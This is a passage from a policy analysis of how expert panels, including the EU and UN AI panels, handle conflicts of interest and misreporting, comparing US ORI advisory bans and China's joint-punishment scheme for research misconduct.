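ICCL wanted the Commission to do more than manage conflicts of interest. It quoted David Michaels, a former head of workplace safety in the US government, who argued that a conflict of interest "must be eliminated". The Commission's approach is milder: it can refuse to appoint a conflicted applicant, or appoint them and keep them out of particular meetings, drafts and votes. ICCL also suggested that if the Commission could not find enough neutral experts, it should consider the others for the AI Act's advisory forum, a separate body for industry, academia and civil society. That would be an openly approved form of displacement, and a fairly harmless one,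 because members of a stakeholder forum are not expected to be neutral.

### The UN panel's duty to disclose

The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its panel in February 2026 from a list recommended by the Secretary-General, António Guterres. More than 2,600 people had applied. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, says their term runs until 11 February 2029. The panel writes an annual report on existing research into non-military AI, along with shorter thematic briefs.

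Members of this panel mostly summarise other people's studies, so misreporting would usually mean describing a study wrongly or leaving it out. That should be easier to catch than an invented test result, since readers can look up the studies, at least when developers have published them in enough detail.

Members of the UN panel must disclose their interests. A late draft of its founding resolution, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, required candidates to provide "full disclosure of all conflicts of interest" when nominated and, if appointed, "on an ongoing basis". It also required them to commit to scientific independence and integrity, but set no penalty for breaching either duty. The UN's *FAQ* on the panel describes the duty to disclose but doesn't mention recusal, suspension or removal.

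The UN appears to have published no rule for any of the three. Oweke, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains part of the reason in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel, so they adopted a vague resolution that doesn't set out how to make the panel's rules of procedure. The panel's bureau, made up of two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs, has to write the rules and apply them. A complaint against a member would therefore go to that member's colleagues, and a co-chair might receive a complaint about their own conduct.

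The General Assembly could presumably remove a member it had appointed. But a vote among governments on whether a scientist had lied would be slow, and states that disliked the scientist's conclusions could use it against them. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The richer countries prevailed, which protects members from political pressure but also leaves nobody outside the panel with a clear mandate to discipline them.

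The UN is also less strict than the EU about members' ties to AI companies. The EU's regulation would bar an employee of an AI provider from its panel. Oweke counts four UN panel members whose main jobs are at big US technology companies, and adds that some of these companies face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their staff. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) reported the selection of a senior director at Google's AI laboratory, who appears to be one of the four. Even an employee who fully declares the job may be unable to publish a damaging result.

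### The dispute over the UN panel's independence

Guterres told a press conference that the UN panel's members were independent of "any government, company, or institution", according to the UN transcript. Tucker and colleagues responded to that kind of assurance in July 2026, after the panel published its preliminary report. The report named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. It gave no amounts or conditions and included no declarations of individual members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of capture and that they don't doubt the members' integrity. Tucker and colleagues are not entirely detached themselves, since one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the earlier UN body that recommended creating the panel.

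They propose that the UN publish every member's interests and create a standing conflict-of-interest committee with rules on recusal. They also want pooled funding, so that no donor's money is tied to a particular output, and a firewall between the panel and its secretariat. A UN office with its own policy agenda currently coordinates the secretariat, although Oweke reports that governments had not wanted to give it the job.

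The proposed recusal committee bears most on sanctions, because it would give the UN a way to act after a member declares a conflict of interest. But a committee limited to conflicts would have no role if a member without one misreported. The other proposal, to publish records of how the panel deliberates and responds to feedback, might do more against misreporting. Readers could see who had argued for leaving a study out and compare the reasons given with the study itself.

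Funding became an issue again in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the investigation. The UN's published procedure goes little further than such an acknowledgement. Under a recusal rule, the UN would next have considered which members should stay out of which chapters. No recusal or resignation appears to have followed.

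Neither the panel nor its defenders seem to have answered these criticisms in detail. The UN's general defence, in its FAQ, is that members serve in a personal capacity and disclose their interests, that the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work, and that the UN doesn't review or approve the findings. This is a good answer to the fear that UN officials will rewrite the science, but it leaves open what happens when a disclosure reveals a problem. Oweke is more sympathetic, and sees the panel's freedom to design its own procedures as an advantage it can still use well.

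### How the climate panel corrects errors

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) adopted stricter rules after an error in its 2007 report on climate impacts, which claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The IPCC admitted in January 2010 that the claim had no sound scientific basis. In 2011 its member governments adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and a protocol for correcting errors.

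Under the conflict-of-interest policy, authors and officials disclose their interests confidentially, and a standing committee reviews them. Someone with a conflict they cannot resolve may lose their role. Tucker and colleagues prefer the medicines agency's approach of publishing individual declarations. For AI they are probably right, because journalists exposed the false references in South Africa and the donor ties at the UN, and journalists can't check a confidential form.

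The IPCC's error protocol applies regardless of anyone's interests. Anybody can report a suspected mistake in a report. The scientists responsible for that part examine it, and the IPCC publishes a correction if they confirm it. The protocol covers only errors that the authors could have avoided with the information available when they wrote, not later findings or differences of opinion about how to interpret the evidence. A critic therefore can't use it to punish dissent, and authors have less reason to hide a mistake than they would if they lost their seats for admitting it.

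Neither IPCC procedure penalises an author who knowingly states something false. Any penalty would come from the author's employer, or from a journal if the author published the claim there. The IPCC relies more on prevention. Oweke puts its assessment cycles at six to seven years, which leaves time for extensive review of drafts. The UN's AI panel reports annually, and its thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. A false statement is more likely to get through a fast process, so the AI panel probably needs an error protocol more than the IPCC does. A protocol would take little effort to adopt, and the bureau has the authority to write one.

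### Members with several roles

As of early December 2026, there is no public report of either AI panel dismissing, suspending or reprimanding a member. This is weak evidence that members are behaving well, because the UN panel is only ten months old and the EU panel six, and a quiet decision to stop giving a member tasks would not be publicly visible.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, co-chairs the UN panel and also sits on the EU one. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) examines his roles in Britain, where he has chaired a government-commissioned report on AI safety, joined the advisory board of a research programme and led a project that the programme funds. Kahl argues that each role can be properly governed without evidence that anyone checks how the roles fit together. Governments have good reasons to want the same few leading scientists, and holding several posts is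 no sign of misconduct.

If the Commission dismissed an expert from the EU panel, the EU regulation wouldn't require it to inform the UN, a national government or a funder. The UN has no published rule that would make an EU dismissal affect membership of its own panel. An expert who lost an EU seat for hiding a contract with a developer could therefore keep a UN seat until 2029, unless colleagues or journalists pressed the UN to act.

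## The US ban on advisory roles for scientists found to have falsified data

Since at least 1994, the US health department has barred scientists who fabricated or falsified data from advising its Public Health Service (PHS), a group of agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research. Neither AI panel has such a ban. The US ban is probably the longest-running example of excluding people for misreporting, and several researchers have studied what happened to the people it punished.

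### How a case reaches a finding

The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) at the Department of Health and Human Services oversees these cases under a federal rule, 42 CFR Part 93. The office dates from 1993, according to the department's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), which revised the rule. Its authority covers biomedical and behavioural research for which an institution has sought or received Public Health Service money.

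The university or other employer first assesses the allegation, then holds an inquiry and, if the evidence justifies it, carries out a full investigation. It sends its report to the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which reviews the evidence, sometimes adds its own analysis, and decides whether to make a federal finding. Loikith and Bauchwitz (2016), in *The Essential Need for Research Misconduct Allegation Audits*, trace this arrangement to a policy from 2000 that ended ORI's direct investigations and required it to focus more on education. They see a conflict because ORI trains and supports the same universities it is supposed to police.

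To make a finding, ORI must prove every element of research misconduct, including the departure from accepted practices, by a preponderance of the evidence. This means showing that misconduct is more likely than not, a much lower standard than criminal courts require.

Even this low standard can be hard to meet with numbers alone. In the earlier example, the model escaped four times in twenty. If one evaluator in fifty would fake the count, a report of two escapes makes falsification only about 9% likely, because about one honest run in five shows two or fewer. A report of none raises the probability to about 64%, just enough for a finding.

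Investigators usually rely on records instead. The revised rule spells out some situations when they may draw an adverse inference, broadly when a researcher destroys records or refuses to hand them over. That would help less in AI evaluation, because investigators could hardly blame an evaluator for failing to produce logs that belong to the developer.

### The penalties and the agreements

The 2005 version of the rule, which still governs allegations received before 2026, lists eleven possible actions. They include several sanctions described earlier, ending a grant, and requiring the employer to certify that data are genuine. In FindLaw's copy, the advisory ban reads "No participation in any advisory capacity to the PHS". In practice it covers committees, boards, peer review of grant applications and consulting.

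An advisory ban applies only to the PHS, whereas a funding bar covers the whole federal government. A scientist with only an advisory ban could therefore still advise the Commerce Department, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests AI models. Anyone vetting an adviser could check ORI's public list, but the ban would not require the department to refuse the scientist.

Most cases that reach a finding end in a voluntary agreement. The scientist accepts penalties for a fixed number of years and gives up the right to contest them, often without admitting anything. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) avoids a hearing, and the scientist may get milder terms. Otherwise, the scientist has 30 days to request a hearing before an administrative law judge, an official who decides disputes inside a government department. The judge recommends a decision, which the assistant secretary for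 health can review, and a separate official decides on any funding bar. A scientist who neither settles nor requests a hearing loses by default. For example, according to ORI records, Daniel Andrade let the 30 days pass after a proposal in December 2025 and received three years of supervision and a three-year advisory ban, with no funding bar.

The penalties match the seriousness of the offence fairly closely. David Resnik, Ferric Fang and colleagues analysed 343 ORI cases from 1993 to 2023 and found that people who had to retract papers or who interfered with the investigation received longer or harsher penalties. Retraction Watch's *What analyzing 30 years of US federal research misconduct sanctions revealed* reports that people who had only plagiarised, or who admitted guilt, received lighter ones. Race, gender and academic rank made no difference. In 65% of the cases, the period of supervision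 or the funding bar lasted three years. Fang thinks a term of that length may cause real hardship without necessarily ending a career.

The same study found that journals had still not retracted 32 papers that ORI said they should. ORI can only ask journals to retract papers, so a false result can go on misleading readers, including government advisers who cite it, long after its author has served a ban.

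### Who is on the list

The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) publishes the names of everyone under a current penalty. In June 2026, 28 of the 31 people listed had an advisory ban. Ten of those 28 had no funding bar, so they could still apply for grants but could not help decide who else received them. Daniel Leong, Sarah Elizabeth Martin and Bret Rutherford have advisory bans that outlast their funding bars by two to four years. The department seems readier to give scientists money again than to take their advice, which makes sense because grant recipients work under supervision and an adviser's judgment is harder to check.

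The yearly totals show the same preference. They come from the Office of Research Integrity's (2023, 2024) annual reports for fiscal 2022 and 2023, and from Mondaq's *Office Of Research Integrity Releases 2024 Annual Report*.

| Year | Findings of misconduct | Advisory bans | Funding bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 2023 | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| 2024 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Over the three years, 25 of 26 findings led to an advisory ban and 10 to a funding bar. Because the advisory ban is close to automatic, researchers have almost no unbanned offenders to compare the banned scientists with, so its effect is hard to measure.

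The ban probably has little effect on many of those on the list. Barbara Redman and Jon Merz, who carried out the first study of careers after ORI findings, kept only 43 of the 106 people found guilty in the period they studied, because they wanted independent investigators and not students or postdocs. A graduate student whom no agency would have invited onto a committee loses nothing by being banned from one. A ban would affect AI advisers more, because they already hold the role it would take away.

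### From a university's finding to a federal ban

Few proven cases lead to a federal ban. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI)'s *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 446 allegations in 2025 and 127 cases closed after a university investigation. In 43 of these cases, the university found no misconduct and ORI agreed. In 82, the university found misconduct, but ORI declined to make its own finding because it thought one was not warranted or considered the university's penalties sufficient. The other two closed with a federal finding.

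Of the cases in which someone had established misconduct, about one in 42 produced a federal finding, compared with six out of 49, or one in eight, in 2024. The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* (2025) called the year's total the lowest since at least 2006, against an average of about ten, and linked the drop to staff cuts and changes of leadership. In the deterrence condition, *p* includes the chance that exclusion follows once an investigation has proved misreporting. An earlier illustration put that chance at one half, which now looks too high.

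A university may still dismiss or supervise a scientist whose case ORI drops, but other institutions may never hear of it. In 2023 ORI proposed to let itself publish notices of university findings that it had not adopted. Universities and others objected on grounds of confidentiality and overreach, and the Department of Health and Human Services removed the proposal from the final rule. The rule also left publication of ORI's own findings optional, though ORI had proposed making it compulsory. A scientist found guilty by a university can therefore apply for a job elsewhere, or for a place on an advisory panel, without appearing on any federal list.

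Loikith and Bauchwitz point to a larger gap earlier in the process. Universities dismiss more than 87% of biomedical misconduct allegations before an inquiry begins, and when the article was published they were not required to keep auditable evidence of their reasons. The 2024 revision partly addresses this by requiring a university that closes a case after the first assessment to keep enough documentation for ORI to review the decision later.

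### The Fernandez case

Ariel Fernandez, an Argentine chemist, held an endowed chair at Rice University and worked mainly by computation, relying on collaborators for laboratory experiments. According to Retraction Watch (2026), the case began in May 2009, when a graduate student, Abhinav Tiwari, was helping to revise a manuscript on combining cancer drugs. Tiwari moved an image in a figure and found a different image underneath, which did not support the paper's hypothesis. He then found images that seemed to come from other authors' articles on unrelated experiments, and told the university.

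Rice's panel concluded that Fernandez had acted intentionally. It noted that he had given inconsistent accounts of who did the experiments, at one point attributing them to scientists at the drug company Eli Lilly. The panel never asked Lilly, because Fernandez had threatened to sue for defamation if it told his contacts there about the allegations. ORI received the university's 92-page report on 30 June 2010.

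Rice then settled with Fernandez. It paid him $240,000, released him from liability, and agreed to end its proceedings without formal findings or sanctions, and he agreed to leave in 2011. ORI was still free to act, but it did not send its charges until 9 November 2022, more than twelve years after the university's report. Fernandez asked for a hearing the next month. The case passed between judges for two years, and on 22 May 2025 an administrative law judge, Margaret Brakebusch, recommended a decision against him without an oral hearing because she found that the decisive facts were not in dispute.

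The assistant secretary's office chose not to review the recommendation, so the misconduct findings became final. According to the Office of Research Integrity's case summary, Fernandez fabricated or falsified results in twelve papers published from 2005 to 2009, four unpublished manuscripts, a presentation and three grant applications. The falsified material included the synthesis of six chemical compounds. A 15-year advisory ban began on 22 June 2025, and a 15-year funding ban on 25 March 2026. Fernandez had remained free to advise the Public Health Service for the sixteen years between the complaint and the advisory ban.

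Fernandez denies misconduct. He argues that the settlement had closed the matter, that the judge ignored expert testimony in his favour, and that his critics got ORI to revive the case after he published a 2021 paper arguing that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a laboratory. He showed Retraction Watch an email, supposedly from an NIH researcher, threatening to reopen the case unless he withdrew the paper, but the outlet could not establish whether the email was genuine. Peter Daszak, a prominent critic of the 2021 paper, said he had never been in contact with ORI. L. Ridgway Scott, a University of Chicago professor who co-authored two of the papers in the case, testified that ORI had misunderstood the science.

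The findings concern papers from more than a decade before the pandemic, and the university had reported on them in 2010, so the evidence of falsification doesn't depend on anyone's view of the virus. But ORI has not publicly explained the twelve-year gap before the charges, and a sanction that comes soon after an unpopular article will look like punishment for the article, whatever the real cause. A decision in 2011 would have avoided that suspicion. For AI advisers, whose findings often annoy a government or a company, a deadline for bringing charges might protect dissenters as much as the accused.

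Long delay also weakens deterrence. If an expert discounts the future at 5% a year, a penalty sixteen years away counts less than half as much as an immediate one, and some experts will have retired by then. Publicity was slow too. The government posted the judge's decision only in February 2026, and the Department of Health and Human Services' *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 5 May. Few people could therefore have known about the advisory ban for most of its first year.

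### A second slow case

Ivana Frech, formerly Ivana De Domenico, had already moved on by the time ORI sanctioned her. In 2011 ORI received allegations that she had manipulated images in papers from the University of Utah, which found misconduct and dismissed her. In 2017 ORI offered a settlement with supervision and training instead of a funding bar, but she refused it. ORI issued its findings and a three-year bar in July 2023, and she missed the 30-day deadline to request a hearing.

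By then Frech had earned a business degree and worked for four years in a University of Iowa laboratory, where she says nobody questioned the accuracy of her work. ORI countered that she had not always been open about her involvement in federally funded research there. She was working at a community hospital when the University of Iowa bought it. The university does not employ people under a funding bar, and she lost the job in January 2024.

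According to Retraction Watch's *Court tosses out researcher’s bid to overturn funding ban*, a federal judge upheld the bar in December 2025 but said the court was not justifying the ten-year delay, which ORI had blamed on its workload and staffing. The judge also said he might not have reached the same conclusion as the official who imposed the bar. The penalty was far worse for Frech than three years without grants, because she lost a job she had already taken. That job was her outside option, so losing it means a lower *W* in the deterrence condition. She would probably have kept the job under an advisory ban alone.

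### Careers after a finding

Redman and Merz (*Science*, 2008) used public records to identify 43 investigators whom ORI had found guilty of misconduct between 1994 and 2001. Wayne State University's *Scientific Misconduct* (2008) says the government had excluded all 43 from PHS advisory boards and two-thirds from grants and contracts. A blog post, *The Impact of Conviction of Scientific Misconduct* (2008), puts the average advisory ban at 3.5 years.

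They could trace the employment of only 28 people. Of the 23 who had worked at universities, ten were still in academia and eight had moved to industry. Katsnelson's *Does fraud mean career death?* reports that among 37 people with usable data, 19 still published at least once a year and 12 had stopped publishing, while the average fell from 2.1 papers a year to 1.0. Only seven agreed to interviews, and Redman thought they were "probably survivors". The seven described serious financial and personal hardship, and several said they could not afford to appeal.

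The closest evidence of displacement in this literature is that eight of the university scientists whom Redman and Merz could trace, about a third, moved to industry. Their new employers were outside the reach of the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) unless they took Public Health Service money. Nobody checked the scientists' later work, so the study shows that they could move beyond ORI's reach, but not whether they misreported there. The 15 people whom the researchers could not find may have had worse careers, or may have hidden their past better.

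*Financial costs and personal consequences of research misconduct resulting in retracted publications* (Stern, Casadevall and colleagues, 2014) reports a larger fall in senior scientists' output after an ORI finding. Among 35 investigators who could be tracked by name and field, the median fell from 2.9 papers a year to 0.25, and the median individual decline was 91.8%. A second search, by name and institution, found that 24 of 44 scientists published nothing in the three years after the finding, but this probably overstates how many stopped, because the search would miss anyone who had moved to another institution. A few scientists, most of whom had not falsified or fabricated data, published as much as before or more.

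NIH grants to the scientists in ORI reports from 1997 to 2007 also fell by 70.5%, from $23.2 million in the five years before each report to $6.8 million in the five years after. Funding had started to fall before the reports came out. Stern and colleagues suggest that the universities' own investigations may already have been hurting the scientists' work, or that money trouble may have contributed to the misconduct. If the first explanation is right, the federal penalty caused only part of the decline.

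Some sanctioned researchers rebuild their careers. Kyle Galbraith, a research integrity officer at the University of Illinois, followed 284 researchers sanctioned over about 25 years and published the results in 2017. Krisch, in *US Researchers Found Guilty of Misconduct Collectively Awarded $101 Million*, reports that 47.2% published at least one study afterwards. Seventeen of the 284, or 6%, won new NIH funding totaling $101 million, an average of nearly $6 million each. According to a reader's comment at Retraction Watch (2017), 12 of the 17 had been faculty members when they committed the misconduct. Senior researchers seem to have had the best chance of rebuilding their careers, and they are also the ones governments ask for advice.

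The grants do not mean that the sanctions failed, because most penalties lapse after about three years, many never included a funding bar, and scientists are meant by law to be eligible again when their term ends. Galbraith, quoted by Medical Brief, read the sums as a sign that NIH "is at least open to second chances". Whether the second chances were deserved depends on the quality of the later research, which he did not examine.

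### Why these studies say little about deterrence

All three studies compare people's records before and after punishment, but none has a comparison group, such as similar offenders who received no federal penalty. Some decline in publishing would have occurred anyway, because a scientist who has just lost a job and a laboratory will publish less. The earlier record is also a poor baseline because it includes the falsified papers.

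The studies provide evidence about incapacitation. A scientist who publishes 92% less has far fewer opportunities to publish false results, and a PHS agency that consults the list can keep a banned scientist off its committees. The studies provide weaker evidence about specific deterrence, because measuring it would require counting false results per paper before and after the penalty. The 343-case analysis suggests that sanctions do not always work on the person punished. Its aggravating factors include breaking an earlier agreement with ORI, so at least some of the people in the data had been through the process before.

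ORI could make a better comparison from its own files. In the 82 cases it declined in 2025, universities had found people guilty but the government did not ban them. If staff shortages decided some of those outcomes, the declined cases would resemble the sanctioned ones more closely than usual, and ORI could follow both groups for a decade. It would have to allow for having dropped weaker or milder cases first. Outside researchers can't make this comparison because the names are confidential.

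General deterrence is harder still to assess, since it concerns people who never appear in ORI's files. Merz told Ball (2008), in *Crime and punishment in the lab*, that his own results "could be seen as undermining the deterrent effect" of the belief that offenders face banishment from academia. If most scientists thought that a finding ended a career, news that many offenders recover might weaken the threat. Lasting damage to an offender's reputation strengthens it. Names leave ORI's list when a penalty expires, but McCook, in *Life After Fraud*, describes scientists who could not find work because an internet search still turned up a three-year penalty from long ago.

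The chance of being caught matters at least as much as the penalty. Stern and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted to falsifying or manipulating data at least once, while journals retract fewer than 0.02% of papers for misconduct. The first figure is a share of scientists and the second a share of papers, so their ratio is not a detection rate. Even so, most falsification probably goes undetected.

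### Comparisons between countries

A study of punished scientists can't show whether a country that punishes misconduct has less of it. Daniele Fanelli, Rodrigo Costas and Vincent Larivière tried to find out in a 2015 paper in *PLOS ONE*. They matched 611 papers retracted in 2010 and 2011 with 1,181 control papers from the same journals and issues, and compared the authors. Authors in countries without research integrity policies were more likely to have a paper retracted, as were those in countries that paid scientists cash for individual publications.

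This is the most direct evidence here on general deterrence, and it suggests that policies have some effect. The result is more impressive because countries with misconduct policies presumably catch more offenders, which should raise their retractions. But these countries also differ from others in many ways, such as how freely junior researchers can criticise senior ones. National policies also combine training, investigation and penalties, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of penalties, let alone that of a ban on advising the government.

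Other countries' use of exclusion is hard to count. *A scoping review of the literature featuring research ethics and research integrity* (Armond, Gordijn and colleagues, 2021) collected 238 misconduct and ethics cases described in academic journals, about 60% of them from the US. Of the 141 with a known outcome, 64 involved retraction, the most common consequence, while 50 involved exclusion from funding and 22 a bar on service. Journals mostly write about famous cases, so these proportions reflect what attracts attention more than what governments do.

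The National Academies' *Fostering Integrity in Research* (2017) opens its chapter on the subject with Redman's 2013 remark that misconduct policy "remains largely untested". Fanelli's comparison appeared after that remark, but the remark still fits advisory bans well. The US has imposed them for three decades, but no one has measured whether scientists who know about them falsify less.

### Which AI researchers the rules cover

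ORI's authority depends on who pays for the research, whatever its subject. It covers a computer scientist who uses an NIH grant to build a system that reads X-rays, and a psychologist who uses one to study how chatbots affect depressed teenagers. If either falsified results, ORI could bar them from advising the PHS. An evaluator who tests whether a model can escape its environment is normally not covered, because the PHS does not fund such work.

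In guidance issued in August 2026, ORI also told PHS-funded researchers to disclose any use of generative AI and to verify the results. Mondaq's *ORI's Guidance On AI Misconduct* (2026) explains that undisclosed use in producing or processing data may itself be evidence of fabrication or falsification, and that disclosure does not excuse a departure from accepted practices. This gives American health researchers a clearer duty than the South African drafters had, but it does not apply to a safety researcher who invents data about a chatbot.

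Academic computer science depends more on the National Science Foundation (NSF), which has its own system for handling misconduct. The NSF's inspector general handles cases and reports to Congress and the foundation's board. The inspector general has powers that ORI lacks, including subpoenas and criminal search warrants. The NSF director's office decides the outcome. The foundation's misconduct rule allows it to bar people from serving as reviewers, advisers or consultants, and to seek a government-wide funding bar. The NSF generally does not name the people it finds guilty, so its findings do less to deter others. This also means that a government looking for AI advisers might not learn of a finding unless the case ended in a funding bar.

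The NSF and ORI also tend to find different people guilty. Loikith and Bauchwitz calculate that from 2003 to 2010 the NSF made an average of 7.0 findings of fabrication or falsification a year against lead researchers and 3.25 against postdocs and students. In ORI's cases, junior people were more likely to be found guilty than professors. This might be because the NSF has stronger investigators, or because medical schools are reluctant to act against professors who bring in large grants. If universities do protect such professors, a ban that relies on universities to investigate will miss many of the experts whom governments are most likely to consult.

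Neither system covers privately funded AI work, including safety research inside the developers and testing that developers or philanthropists pay for. An evaluator who falsified a result in such work could present it to a Senate committee without breaching any federal research rule, although knowingly lying to Congress or a federal agency can be a crime. The evaluator's employer could investigate, but it would have no office like ORI to report to.

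According to Mondaq's *Research Integrity Could Become The New Funding Edge*, a rule proposed by the White House budget office in May 2026 would tell agencies to weigh an institution's commitment to research integrity when they award grants. The rule may increase pressure on universities, though not on private evaluators. AI departments with federal funding would have a financial reason to take misconduct seriously, but they might also have a reason to find less of it if agencies count proven cases against them.

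Fernandez's funding bar rested on a general clause rather than a research rule. The clause lets agencies exclude anyone for a cause "so serious or compelling" that it affects their present responsibility. An agency could in principle use it against a private evaluator who lied about a model and who holds, or is likely to seek, federal grants or contracts. The agency would have to prove the lie on its own, without a university investigating first.

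## China's disqualification of researchers from expert panels

The US advisory ban applies to only one group of health agencies. Since 2018 China has tried to close such gaps by having many agencies act against the same person at once. It also excludes researchers from expert roles far more often. The US imposed 25 advisory bans in three years, while Chinese institutions disqualified medical researchers 855 times in cases from a single year.

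### The joint-punishment scheme of 2018

Scientists and journalists had long complained that scattered rules and overlapping jurisdictions made it hard to deal with research misconduct, according to China Daily (2020). In May 2018 the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines on which agencies should investigate it. That November, 41 government and Party bodies adopted a memorandum, *关于对科研领域相关失信责任主体实施联合惩戒的合作备忘录* (National Development and Reform Commission, 2018), with 43 penalties. The signatories included the science ministry, the central bank, the supreme court and the Party's organisation department, which manages official appointments.

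Under the scheme, the science ministry keeps a list of people and organisations that have committed serious misconduct, shares it with the other signatories through a national credit-information platform and publishes it online. Each signatory then applies the penalties within its own powers. The list can include people who run or evaluate publicly funded projects, experts who review them, companies and institutes.

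One of the 43 penalties directly affects who gives advice, because agencies are to give weight to a listing when they choose review experts. Others remove offenders from posts in learned societies, block their nomination to the two national academies and restrict their recruitment to the civil service and public institutions. About half, such as limits on issuing bonds, apply mainly to companies. Some are weaker than press accounts suggested. For example, Pesquisa FAPESP's *Multiple sanctions for ethical misconduct* reported that offenders could be refused bank loans, but under the memorandum banks are only asked to take a listing into account.

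### The rules of 2022 and 2026

In August 2022, the science ministry and 21 other bodies issued the current rules for investigating and punishing research misconduct, *科研失信行为调查处理规则* (2022). The researcher's employer normally investigates and has six months to finish, though this can be extended by up to six more. In the US, Ariel Fernandez's case took sixteen years from the first complaint to the advisory ban.

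One penalty disqualifies a researcher for a fixed period from acting as a review expert, nominating others or being nominated. The disqualification lasts up to three years for fairly serious misconduct, three to five for serious misconduct and more than five for the worst cases. Anyone who receives it must also be entered in a national database of serious misconduct, and government departments can then punish them jointly.

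These rules punish false research by taking away an expert role, much as the US ban does. A newer order, the science ministry's *科学技术活动违规行为调查处理规定* (2026), also punishes bad advice. It took effect on 20 March 2026, replacing a provisional version from 2020, and extends enforcement from science departments to every department that runs research programmes. Experts break the rules if they hide an interest, lobby other members of a panel or give an "improper" opinion. Outside organisations that provide testing or evaluation break the rules if they issue false or inaccurate conclusions. The usual penalty for an expert is a ban on taking part in publicly funded science, for up to three years in milder cases and for life in the worst.

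Neither the EU nor the UN panel has a published rule that deals with false findings as directly as the Chinese order does. The order would cover an evaluator who misreported a test in a state-funded AI project, but might not cover one who misreported a test of a commercial model for a regulator. It doesn't define an improper opinion, so it could penalize dissent. It could also penalize honest errors, because it covers inaccurate conclusions. Under a general clause, investigators must consider how far the person was at fault, which gives honest experts some protection.

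Guangming Online's *涉数据造假、论文买卖等 国家卫健委通报28起医学论文造假违规案例* (2026) reproduces a notice of 10 July from the National Health Commission, which oversees hospitals. One doctor involved in buying experimental data received a ten-year funding bar and a five-year ban on expert roles. Another, whose paper contained an invented research process and altered records, received a lifetime funding bar and a ten-year ban on expert roles. In November the commission announced a ten-year funding bar and a six-year expert ban for a doctor who had bought a paper published in 2017, according to ScienceNet's *严重学术造假！国家卫健委通报一批调查处理结果* (2026). Unlike some American advisory bans, these end before the funding bars, so the researchers could return to judging other people's projects while still barred from applying for funding themselves.

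### The study of 2,584 medical authors

The best data on how often Chinese institutions use the expert ban come from Peng, Hu and colleagues' *Scientific misconduct responsibility attribution* (*PLOS ONE*, 2024). They collected 22 sets of medical misconduct cases published by the science ministry, dated June 2021 to May 2022. After removing duplicates, they had 550 English-language papers with 2,584 authors, and they recorded each author's position in the byline and each penalty.

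The institutions held 1,462 of the 2,584 authors responsible and cleared the other 1,122. Those held responsible received an average of about 2.5 penalties.

| Penalty | Times imposed |
|---|---|
| Disqualification for a period as nominator, nominee or assessment expert | 855 |
| Formal warning interview | 545 |
| Public notice within a certain range | 527 |
| Ineligibility for awards, talent titles or promotion | 499 |
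| Limits on taking graduate students | 359 |
| Loss of funding obtained through misconduct | 304 |
| Loss of high-level expert titles or seats on academic bodies | 260 |
| Bar on publicly funded research for a period | 252 |
| Suspension of funded work until the problem is corrected | 78 |
| Loss of awards or job titles obtained through misconduct | 23 |
| Entry in the database of serious misconduct | 11 |

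Disqualification was the most common penalty, more than three times as frequent as a bar on publicly funded research. In the mostly American cases that Armond and colleagues collected, bars on funded research were more common than disqualification. A likely reason for the pattern in China is that a hospital loses nothing itself when it disqualifies a doctor from panels, but may lose a grant if the doctor can't take part in funded research.

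The figure of 855 overstates how many working advisers lost a role, because it combines assessment experts with people who nominate others or hope to be nominated. The study doesn't show how many of them had ever sat on a panel. The 260 who lost a title or a seat on an academic body are probably a better guide to how many held influential positions.

These cases are also a weak test of joint punishment because only 11 authors were entered in the database. At least 844 of the disqualifications therefore came without the entry that triggers action by other agencies, so most of the cases show ordinary exclusion by an employer. The rule that makes entry compulsory came three months after the last case.

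### Why closing other outlets should deter

The National Development and Reform Commission's *关于对统计领域严重失信企业及其有关人员开展联合惩戒的合作备忘录*, a companion memorandum on false statistics, sums up joint punishment in the slogan that those who break trust in one place face limits everywhere. In the deterrence condition, *g* < *p*(*V* − *W*), joint punishment lowers *W*, the value of the best outlet still open after exclusion.

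In the earlier example, with a role worth 100, *p* at 0.3 and an outlet worth 60, the expected loss was 12, less than the gain of 20. If other agencies bar the expert from enough roles to reduce the outlet's value to 20, the expected loss rises to 24, which exceeds the gain. With fewer outlets, displacement inside the country should also fall.

But closing outlets can't make up for a low chance of detection. If *p* is 0.05, the expected loss is only 5 even when *W* is zero. To deter this expert, the state would have to push *W* below −300 by taking away things that never depended on the advisory role, such as a public-sector job or access to credit. That may be why the 2018 list extends so far beyond research.

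The scheme restricts public employment and asks financial regulators to consider a listing when they approve senior managers, but it doesn't stop an ordinary private company from hiring an offender, and it has no force abroad. For an AI expert, the best alternative to a government panel is often a job at a developer, and the scheme does least to restrict those jobs.

The scheme's reach in practice is hard to establish. At a press conference on 29 September 2026, the vice-minister Qiu Yong said that officials use the database to vet research projects, elections to the national academies and science awards, and apply joint punishment to people with a record (Zhou, 2026, *科技部：牵头开展学术不端撤稿论文专项整治工作*). All three uses are within science. The 2018 memorandum allows agencies to report back regularly on the penalties they have applied, but figures on those penalties do not appear to be public.

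### Retractions before and after 2018

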